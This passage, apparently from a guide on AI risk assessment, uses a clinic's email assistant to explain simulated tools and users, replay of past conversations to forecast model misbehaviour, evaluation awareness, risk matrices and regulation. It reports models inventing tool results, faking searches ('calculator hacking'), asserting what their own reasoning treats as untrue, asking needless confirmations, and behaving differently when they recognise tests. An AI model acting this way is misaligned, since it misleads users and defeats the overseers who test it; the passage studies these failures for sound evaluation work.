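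At the clinic, the analyst would first give the second model a description of the calendar and the situation she wants to test. When the assistant asks for free slots with the nurse, the second model replies in place of a real calendar with plausible times, such as Tuesday at 10:20 and Thursday at 11:40. The assistant picks one and orders the move, and the second model confirms it. A third model then reads the whole record and judges whether the assistant did anything dangerous. No patient receives an email, so the analyst can safely test whether the assistant would disclose a record. She can also instruct the second model to create difficulties, for example by returning two patients with the same name.

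Ruan and colleagues tested agents on 144 tasks with 36 sets of tools. People who checked the results judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified would have been failures in the real world. That is good enough for discovering hazards, since a person can discard the false alarms, but too low for estimating a failure rate, especially as the figure does not cover failures that the simulation missed.

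A model that simulates a calendar can make errors that a real calendar cannot, such as losing a change it confirmed ten steps earlier or offering a slot on a Sunday. The simulation also includes only the problems that somebody has thought of. The second model would not close the eleven o'clock slot on Thursday unless the analyst had told it to, in which case she would already know about the problem.

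Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined how realistic simulated tools can be. The researchers work at OpenAI, and they used about 120,000 records of a coding agent at work for the company's own employees. A newer model, GPT-5.5, redid the last part of each task, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. It could draw on four aids:

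- the original record, so that it could give an identical command the same result as before,
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no network,
- a database of past commands and the responses to them,
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated endings of each task in random order and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.5 per cent with all four. Guessing would produce a rate of 50 per cent.

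This is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were the same model, so both may have the same mistaken idea of what a real response looks like. A response could also pass this test by looking realistic while being wrong, as when a simulated calendar reports a plausible free slot that is actually taken. A stricter check is whether the agent behaves in the simulation as it does in real work. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original records. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the rates as only just within the margin of error.

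The original record helps less when the new model takes a different path, because the record has no result to copy for that path. At the clinic, for example, a record of how the old assistant moved a visit to Tuesday doesn't show what the calendar would have returned for Friday. A new model's behaviour is also most likely to surprise people in these cases.

Most clinics could not supply such aids, but a calendar is much simpler than a company's codebase, so the supplier could run the assistant on a real copy of the calendar software with invented patients. A language model would then be used only for what the supplier cannot copy.

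### A model in place of the user

A language model can also play the patient. The analyst gives it the profile of a patient, such as a woman with a five-day-old wound who is in a hurry and doesn't like to make a fuss, and lets it exchange emails with the assistant. Unlike a fixed test message, the simulated patient can respond to what the assistant writes, so the analyst can see how a conversation develops.

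The experiment by Bean and colleagues showed that simulated patients do better than people and are a poor guide to which scenarios people find hard. The analyst therefore can't correct the simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

A failure is easier to interpret than a success. If the assistant ignores a symptom that a clear and patient simulated user has stated, it will probably ignore it in a real patient's muddled email too. The analyst can use simulated patients to find such failures first and save her staff's time for the scenarios the assistant passes.

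### Replaying past conversations

In replay, the user's words are real because they come from the past. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use. Each conversation is cut off after one of the user's messages, so that the old model's reply and everything after it are gone.
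2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a method of measuring each one, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, they apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

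The supplier of the clinic's assistant could do this every time it replaced the language model. Suppose it replays 7,800 messages from 13 weeks and finds that the new model would have sorted 39 urgent ones, or 0.5 per cent of the total, as administrative. The clinic should then expect about three such mistakes a week. Checking this forecast after the release would take some effort, because nobody at the clinic rereads administrative messages. Somebody would have to review a sample of them in the same way as before the release.

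The clinic could use replay even before it first installs the assistant, by replaying last year's emails to the receptionists. It would have to protect the patients' privacy, as OpenAI had to protect its users'. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. They also left out business customers and conversations with attachments, so their results may not hold for those.

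### How good the forecasts were

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four successive versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as claiming to work on a task in the background. GPT-5 itself judged which replies contained misbehaviour.

The simplest question is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests this by giving each model difficult prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared replay with difficult prompts for forbidden content, looking only at behaviours whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92 per cent of these cases, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

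Those percentages represent 12 and seven cases out of 13. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. None of the models produced extremist content in response to those prompts, so the comparison showed no direction, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three cases, replay was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. Replay still did better, and its success with extremism counts in its favour, but 13 cases are too few to establish how much better it is.

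Forecasting the actual rate is harder. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so that a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about seven. Four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the quality varied (figures per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
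| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times more common than forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

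This assumption, that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model, was a strong competitor overall. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. To calculate the average, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty. If the forecast rate is p and the behaviour occurs in K of N replies, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is smallest when p equals the observed rate, K/N. Frequent behaviours can influence this average much more than rare ones. The forecast for presenting untrue things as true was bad enough to decide the result, and without it replay would have won. But replay also owed much of its score to a single good forecast, the one about tool results. The comparison therefore depends on a few behaviours and settles little in either direction.

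Replay's forecasts were closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Accuracy matters more for the behaviours that change, because a developer mainly needs warning of changes. Before a release, however, nobody knows which behaviours will change, and a forecast of a large change may itself be wrong.

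OpenAI describes the forecasts as registered in advance. Williams and colleagues report that they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, then improved their simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published comparisons use the April forecasts and include two corrections that the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, both of which made the competing methods look better. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before the release, did not beat either competitor by a statistically significant margin.

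There is less evidence that replay can find new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers know of only one new kind from this period, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit would have found it before the release, but they ran the audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. Like other sampling, replay is limited when behaviour is rare, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

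### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs from real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users:

| Comparison | What differs | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own users' messages, against GPT-5.4 in use | The surroundings | Simulation |
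| GPT-5.4 replaying the old model's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replaying its own | The messages | Change in use |
| GPT-5.4 replaying the old model's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in use | Both | Whole forecast |

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation, which is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but cannot stop people from changing what they write. If the simulation had reproduced real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the simulation was off mainly because they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this, but the study does not include a new forecast that shows the correction works.

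Users' messages changed less than one might expect, perhaps because people used each version of GPT-5 in much the same way as the last. The clinic can't count on this when it replaces receptionists with an assistant, since patients may write differently to software. Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay, although OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. A clinic that replays only recent messages in July would also miss those sent during flu season.

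### Whether outsiders can check

OpenAI developed this method, tested it on its own models, used one of those models as the judge, and compared the results with records that nobody else can see. The researchers reported their failures and corrections in unusual detail, but an independent group could not repeat the main study.

Williams and colleagues therefore also tried replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had three versions of GPT-5 write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

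Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and the judge relied on it to recognise dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

An outside auditor could use forecasts of this quality to learn roughly which problems are common, but they would be little help in choosing between two similar models. It also helps that WildChat consists of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT. WildChat would be a poor substitute for the clinic's inbox, where people ask for appointments and mention symptoms in passing. Clinics with the same supplier could remove names and other identifying details from their messages, pool them, and let an auditor replay them.

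### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only then, and so pass every test while still being unsafe. This ability is called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as the likelier one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

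Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They had it work through conventional tests, real conversations and replayed ones. Separate copies of the model then read the transcripts, guessed which came from tests, and looked for signs that the model had thought about being tested:

| Share of transcripts (per cent) | Conventional tests | Real use | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy identifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100 | 5.38 | 5.1 |
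| The model reasons about who is overseeing or grading it | 0.84–76.0 | 0.12 | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use |
| The model states in its reasoning that someone is testing its conduct | 1.2–26.8 (tests of conduct only) | 0.018 | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use |

The conventional tests included exam questions, programming tasks and situations that tempt a model to cheat or deceive. They were mostly recognizable as tests from obvious features of their format, such as a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations mistaken for tests tended to come from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

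The first row measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show whether the model noticed during the test or behaved differently as a result. The other two rows come closer to measuring this, but they miss cases where the model noticed without writing so in its reasoning. Replay removes most of the clues that would let a model behave differently in a test, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves naturally.

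The clinic's analyst can easily leave such clues. Her patients might all be named Test and born on 1 January, the calendar might be empty, and every message might contain exactly one hidden symptom. She would do better to start from real emails and a copy of a real week's calendar, with names replaced consistently. She can then use the researchers' check by mixing her test messages with real ones and asking a separate copy of the model which are tests. If it identifies most of her test messages as tests but few of the real ones, she should rewrite the test messages before relying on the results.

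### After the reply

A replayed conversation ends with the assistant's reply, so it misses the many breakdowns of interpretation and coordination that begin after it. The person who wrote the last message will never see the new reply, so nobody can misunderstand it, trust it too much or give up. Replay can show whether the new assistant flags the message about the hot dressing, but not whether the nurse notices the flag among 30 others or whether the patient takes an automatic question about fever as proof that someone is looking after her.

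Williams and colleagues tried continuing the simulation for several messages, and in early experiments this did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they measured what the model writes in a single reply, which may be enough to forecast how often it invents facts. They did not set out to study whether a person acts on an invented fact.

Longer conversations are also hard to replay because the later messages depend on the old assistant's replies. The patient who asked twice for an earlier visit then wrote, "Fine, leave it." If the supplier replays that third message, the new assistant sees the two unhelpful replies that the old one drafted. If the new assistant had been in use from the start, it might have offered her a visit on Monday, and she would never have written the third message, or it might have annoyed her even more. The replay shows how the new assistant handles a conversation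 that the old one spoiled, which is useful to know, but that situation may no longer arise after the old assistant is replaced.

The replay wouldn't show the closed Thursday either. It would include the patient's email and a correct reply moving her to a free slot, but not the receptionist with her printed list, who left no trace in the inbox.

To see what happens after the assistant replies, the analyst can combine replay with a staff session. She first has the assistant process a few thousand old messages and picks out perhaps 50 replies and flags, including some that look good. The receptionists and the nurse then deal with these during a simulated morning, with the telephone ringing. The analyst also shows the emails to a few patients and asks each what they would do next. If a patient reads "Your request has been received" and says she would now wait for the nurse to ring, the analyst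 has found a loss scenario that had passed as a success in the replay.

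## From scenarios to a decision about release

Suppose the analyst tests the assistant on 200 emails like the one about the hot dressing, in which a patient asks to move her wound check and mentions a symptom near the end. The assistant alerts the nurse to 170 of them and moves the other 30 visits without asking anyone. The clinic receives about six such emails a week, so it can expect roughly one visit a week to be moved dangerously (6 × 15 per cent = 0.9). The practice manager has to decide what to change, and then whether the remaining risk is low enough for the assistant to start work.

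### Changing the design

The 30 moves violate the clinic's existing constraint that the assistant must not move a visit when the patient's message mentions a new symptom. A second constraint is that if the assistant does move such a visit, a clinician must find out in time to see the patient on the original day. With both written down, the designers can look for ways to prevent these moves and ways to discover them.

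| Change | Effect on the hot dressing | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission: the assistant only proposes new dates for wound checks | A receptionist reads the email before the visit moves | Patients wait longer for an answer |
| Add a confirmation: a receptionist approves every move of any visit | The same | She approves so many harmless moves that she stops reading |
| Shorten a delay: the nurse reads the log of moves, with the emails attached, every afternoon | The visit moves, but the nurse can ring the patient the same day | The nurse has less time for urgent messages |

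The first two changes differ in how often the receptionist has a reason to refuse. Suppose patients ask for 200 moves a week, 30 of them for wound checks. If she has to approve every move, only about one in 215 is a dangerous move that the assistant has missed. If only the wound-check moves need her approval, about one in 28 is. Carlucci and colleagues warn of alert fatigue but did not measure it, so the clinic has to find out how carefully its own receptionists read the requests they approve.

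It chooses the first change, and the analyst reruns the scenario. She gives the receptionists the 30 emails that the assistant got wrong, scattered among ordinary requests over several simulated mornings. They stop 20 of the moves and approve 10. Together, the assistant and the receptionists now miss about 5 per cent of these symptoms instead of 15. But with only 30 emails, the true share of these moves that the receptionists approve could plausibly be from 17 to 53 per cent. They may also approve a larger share in ordinary work, because the rehearsal contained more dangerous requests than a real week and so kept them alert.

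The analyst also has to rerun scenarios that the assistant passed before the change. Back then, a patient who wrote on Monday that she could not come on Tuesday got a new date within a minute. Now her request waits for a receptionist, and if nobody reaches it in time, she misses her visit and has no other booked. In STPA terms, the clinic has made one unsafe command less likely (moving an appointment when it should not be moved) and another more likely (not moving one when the patient needs it moved). The clinic could put requests about the next two days at the top of the queue, but the analyst would then have to rerun the scenarios again.

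### Severity and likelihood

The clinic has dozens of scenarios and cannot give them all this much attention before release. Khlaaf sets priorities with a hazard risk index, which she takes from an American military standard. Each hazard gets a number for its severity and a letter for its likelihood, from A ("frequent") to E ("improbable"). The assessor works out the index again after each change to the design. The severity categories might apply to the clinic as follows:

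| Category | Part of Khlaaf's definition | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | A patient dies of an infection after the assistant postpones her visit |
| 2, critical | Consequential error to many individuals | 105 patients receive the wrong day |
| 3, major | Injury to a few individuals | A patient spends a week in hospital |
| 4, minor | Injury without long-term harm | A wound heals a few days late |

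The hot dressing could end in category 1, 3 or 4, so the assessor has to decide which outcome to enter. The probability letters are no easier to assign. Khlaaf defines "occasional" as a probability from one in 1,000 to one in ten but does not state the unit. If the clinic counts per message, that is 0.6 to 60 events a week. A change that reduced dangerous moves from 50 a week to one would leave the letter, and therefore the index, unchanged.

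Khlaaf excludes estimating likelihoods from the scope of her paper and regards it as an open problem for AI. Replaying old messages can show how often the assistant makes a mistake, but not how often the mistake injures a patient.

### The case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns severity and likelihood into a priority. Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of his points is that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a clinic calls a hazard frequent if it puts someone in hospital at least once a year, and severe if each stay lasts at least ten days. A hazard that causes one ten-day stay a year is both, so it gets the top rating, although it causes only ten hospital days a year. A hazard that causes a 100-day stay 0.9 times a year just misses "frequent" and gets a middle rating, although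 it causes 90 hospital days a year.

Cox calculated that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can do worse than chance. The clinic's hazards roughly follow this pattern, since wrong dates are common and mostly harmless.

Some replies accept the mathematics and try to improve the design. In *Improving risk matrices* (2012), E. S. Levine recommends logarithmic scales, on which each level is, for example, ten times the one below. If the levels are numbered consecutively, the assessor can add the likelihood and severity numbers. Each level is uncertain by up to a factor of ten, so the product of likelihood and severity is uncertain by up to a factor of 100. Two hazards whose sums differ by at least two are always in the right order, but those with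 equal or neighbouring sums may not be. In *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), Nijs Jan Duijm proposes a diagram with continuous scales, which removes the arbitrary boundaries between cells.

These repairs would remove the reversal in the example. They do not help an assessor who has no idea how often the hazard occurs or who cannot decide whether to classify the hot dressing as a late recovery or a death.

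### Estimating each step towards the harm

The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. Assessors trace a path from some feature of the AI system, such as a tool it can use, to the eventual harm. They divide the path into parts, estimate likelihood and severity within broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The framework is meant for harm to society at large, but the clinic can use the same approach for the hot dressing:

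| Step | Estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a year that ask to move a wound check and mention a symptom late | 312 | Treated as exact | Last year's inbox |
| The assistant proposes a new date and does not alert the nurse | 15% | 10–21% | 200 test emails |
| A receptionist approves | 33% | 17–53% | Rehearsal with 30 emails |
| The symptom is an infection that needs prompt treatment | 10% | 3–30% | The nurse's guess |
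| The patient gets no other help and ends up in hospital | 10% | 3–30% | The nurse's guess |

Multiplying the estimates gives 0.16 hospital stays a year, or about one every six years. The result ranges from about one stay in 200 years, if every step is at its lowest value, to three a year, if every step is at its highest. The steps are unlikely to all be at the same extreme unless several of the estimates rest on the same mistaken belief. Most of the uncertainty comes from the nurse's two guesses, so the analyst would learn more from last year's records of infected wounds than from another 200 test emails.

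Even a much narrower range can change the order of two hazards. Suppose the other hazard is that a receptionist sends an "administrative" draft containing wrong advice about a medicine. The clinic thinks this would put a patient in hospital somewhere between once in 100 years and once in ten:

| Hazard | Stays a year | Days per stay | Hospital days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed wound check | 0.16 | 7 | 1.1 |
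| Wrong advice, low estimate | 0.01 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Wrong advice, high estimate | 0.1 | 30 | 3.0 |

The wound check ranks well above the advice at the low estimate but below it at the high estimate, even if the figure for the wound check is exact. The order matters only if the clinic can't afford to deal with both hazards. In that case, it should compare the costs of the remedies, or spend a day narrowing the estimate, before it trusts the ranking.

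### Whether to rank at all

Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because they thought estimates from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". In their view, every stage of the calculation fails for loss of control over an AI system. There is no established way to divide the path into steps, no catastrophe has yet occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are immature. They note that other researchers have modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks numerically, using a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data. They object to numbers without data, so they leave the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident histories and its reviewers' workload.

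Wisakanto and colleagues reply, in effect, that assessors already rank hazards when they choose what to test, because that choice reflects a view about which risks matter. Current assessors often leave that view undocumented. If an analyst guesses that one hot dressing in ten is a serious infection and uses that guess to decide which scenario to examine first, a colleague can dispute it only if she has written it down.

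This is a good argument for writing estimates down, but a weaker one for combining them. Probabilistic risk assessment earned its reputation partly on machinery whose components have known failure rates, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that an AI model does not divide into such components. A report card also makes it easy to read the result without the assumptions. But a manager with an unranked list of hazards and time to deal with only a few will have to choose by instinct. The disagreement depends largely on what readers do with a range as wide as the clinic's, which neither paper tests. If they remember only "once in six years", the estimate has misled them.

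The clinic is better placed than an outsider because it has the inbox, the receptionists and the nurse. It can reasonably rank hazards whose ranges do not overlap and leave the others unordered.

### What the rules require, and of whom

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, requires signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Signatories decide what number of scenarios and level of detail are "appropriate". They then model the risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm, in figures or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". They may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable with a safety margin, which must allow for tests that missed some of the model's capabilities and for safeguards that people bypass.

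The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind this chapter are binding. A developer may show by other means that it meets them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties, which the Commission gained the power to enforce on 2 August 2026. The chapter covers models, not the products that other companies build with them, so it does not apply to the clinic. It applies to the supplier only if the supplier develops such a model itself.

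Article 9 of the AI Act is closer to the clinic's case. The 2024 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which would include a receptionist approving changes in batches. One paragraph requires measures only against risks from intended use, but a later one extends the duty to all the risks evaluated.

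The Article also requires providers to first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards against what they cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. A supplier that could have withheld the permission could not simply remind the receptionists to read carefully. Before release, the supplier must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance.

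These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Those laws include the ones on medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

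Whether the clinic's assistant is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Annex III includes systems for the emergency triage of patients, but a supplier could argue that sorting an inbox is not emergency triage. Under Annex I, the classification can depend on whether the AI is a "safety component" of a product. Under the Omnibus, that term excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as assisting users or making a service more efficient. A supplier that advertises shorter queues therefore has a better argument for exemption than one that advertises detecting urgent symptoms, although a patient with a hot dressing could come to the same harm with either product.

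England's rules for health software do not depend on this classification. Two NHS standards issued under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 require hazard logs. DCB0129 requires one from the manufacturer, and DCB0160 requires one from the organisation deploying the software. In the 2018 editions, the log records each hazard with its causes, its possible effect on patients, the controls, and the remaining risk. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work. The accompanying guidance offers a five-by-five risk matrix, so Cox's criticisms apply here too. The deploying organisation's separate log is valuable because the manufacturer is unlikely to know about a receptionist's printed list.

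| Rule | Whom it binds | The clinic in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Not bound |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not bound, though its supplier may be |
| DCB0129 | Manufacturers of health software used in England | Not bound, though its supplier is if the clinic is in England |
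| DCB0160 | Health organisations in England that use such software | Bound if it treats NHS patients in England |

### Deciding on release

Suppose the clinic decided before testing that it would accept at most one hospital stay in five years from the hot dressing. The central estimate, one in a little over six years, meets this limit. The highest estimate, three a year, is 15 times the limit, so the assistant fails with any reasonable safety margin.

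The manager should also ask how well the clinic does without the assistant. If the receptionists miss 10 per cent of the late symptoms when they read the same emails without it, using the assistant halves that figure, and refusing to release it would leave patients worse off. The analyst can measure how many they miss by giving them the 200 emails without the assistant's proposals. Article 9 requires only that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable, and does not specify whether to compare it with a fixed limit or with current practice.

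Article 9 requires a judgement about the overall risk as well as about each hazard. If the clinic has 40 hazards and each leads to one hospital stay every five years, every hazard meets the limit, but together they cause eight hospital stays a year.

The manager can also release part of the assistant. It could begin by sorting messages and drafting replies, while requests to move a wound check go straight to the nurse until the analyst has better figures for infections. The Code requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, and the clinic would benefit from doing the same. One such condition is a new language model from the supplier, because the 15 per cent figure applies only to the model the analyst tested. Before release, the clinic should decide who will withdraw the assistant's permissions if the model changes,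 until the analyst has repeated the test.

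## Whether the predictions come true

Every loss scenario the clinic writes down is a claim about what could go wrong. Researchers can check the methods behind these claims by seeing whether separate teams find the same hazards in the same system (reliability), whether a team's list includes the hazards that later occur (predictive validity), and whether people come to less harm after an analysis.

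The analysis is meant to reduce harm, but researchers almost never measure whether it does. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) explain in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that the effect of the analysis would be difficult to isolate. For example, a clinic that analyses its assistant may also train its staff better. Losses are also rare. The clinic's central estimate is that a postponed wound check will put a patient in hospital about once in six years. If an analysis halved that rate, researchers would have to follow about 300 clinics with an analysis and 300 without one for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

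Acting on a good analysis also removes some of the evidence that it was right. If the clinic responds to the hot dressing scenario by stopping the assistant from moving wound checks, the predicted injury never happens and the scenario looks like a false alarm.

### Two teams and one service

Potts and colleagues studied reliability in a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Patients come in about every six to eight weeks for a blood test and a new dose. The researchers formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks but used different methods.

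One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which the facilitators go through the tasks and ask what would happen if something departed from normal practice, for example, if nobody obtained the patient list. The other group used a version of FMEA adapted for health care (HFMEA), looking for ways each task could fail and rating each failure for likelihood and severity.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
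|---|---|---|
| Length of the session | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The groups also disagreed about the worst risks. Of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated most serious and wanted to pursue, none had a full match on the other list and seven had no match at all, including the risk that staff would record the wrong dose.

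Potts and colleagues estimate from the overlap that the service had about 190 risks, counting each partial match as half a match. The two groups found roughly 110 distinct risks between them, so about 80 would be missing from both lists. The true number may be higher, because the shared diagram and facilitators probably led the groups towards the same risks.

The experiment can't show why the lists differed, because the groups differed in their method, their members and the time they had. Nine of the ten participants thought they needed more time. Potts and colleagues reply that a structured method is supposed to make the result depend less on who takes part. Deciding which risks matched was also hard. Two researchers compared the lists independently, and at first their agreement was only moderate (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

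In an earlier hospital study, two groups within one NHS trust separately applied the same method, FMEA, to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Although the groups described the process of care in much the same way, they reached different conclusions about what could go wrong and how severe it would be, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website of the US government.

### What both teams can miss

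Even if teams agreed, their lists could still be incomplete. The diagram in the warfarin study covered only work that the service controlled. Interviews, observation and investigations of past incidents had already identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither team mentioned needle safety or the possibility of the computer record contradicting the paper record that patients carry.

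The HFMEA group began to discuss an important subject, whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list.

The clinic could make the same mistake with its map of who controls what. The map doesn't include the laboratory that analyses blood samples, so two teams working from it might agree and still overlook the delayed test result. Potts and colleagues recommend writing down every issue that seems out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. At the clinic, a receptionist could then record that the laboratory is often late, even if nobody had planned to analyse it.

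### Checking a list against incident records

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the results of the two antibiotic groups with the trust's incident reports. They found 52 reports about the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009, of which 22 concerned the kind of use the groups had analysed. Thirteen of the 22, or 59 per cent, were of a type the groups had listed. With so few reports, the true share could plausibly be from 36 to 79 per cent.

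Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, the most common type of failure in the reports. The other two were prescriptions for the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body). It is not unusual for a nurse to forget a dose, so the groups' failure to list this is more worrying than it looks from the percentage alone.

The test was also retrospective. The groups met in 2009, after the incidents had happened, and their members may have remembered some of them. This should have made the task easier than real prediction.

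However, incident reports are a poor measure of what happens in a hospital. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6 per cent of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records. If the same share applied here, a failure that happened every month would appear in the database about twice in three years. An analyst therefore can't dismiss a predicted failure as a false alarm just because nobody has reported it.

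This also makes the groups' likelihood estimates hard to judge. They expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The groups also gave much higher severity scores, perhaps because they imagined the worst result, while the staff had seen what happened to the patient, which was usually little or no harm.

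FMEA then multiplies the scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, each from 1 to 10. Shebl and colleagues object that such scores only rank failures, so a score of 8 needn't mean twice as much as a score of 4. If difficulty of detection is 8 in both cases, a failure with severity 3 and probability 8 gets the same product, 192, as one with severity 8 and probability 3. Raising each severity by one point brings the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

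The researchers also asked 56 colleagues to comment on the groups' results. Only three replied, but one pointed out that the groups had overlooked checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. The clinic could find gaps with little effort by asking someone who was not at the meeting to read the list.

Failure mode and effects analysis remains in use despite these doubts. *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) remarks that one might assume such a widely used tool would have an established evidence base. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025), 48 still used the method.

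### Whether STPA does better

The health-care studies tested older methods. Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that, in comparisons, STPA found all the causes that such methods found, as well as others. They also write that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about.

Hiding the accident from the analysts is important because anyone who knows how a spacecraft crashed can easily steer the analysis towards the cause. The choice of accident can also favour one method. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander suits STPA because every part worked. A method that examines parts would be better suited to an accident caused by a corroded tank. Leveson and Thomas also have an interest in the result.

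Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA and FRAM for their coding agent based on what each method assumes. They set FMEA aside because it lists the failures of single components, and HAZOP because it assumes a well-defined process with a clear purpose. This is a reasonable way to choose, but a method that suits a problem in principle can still give different results when different analysts use it.

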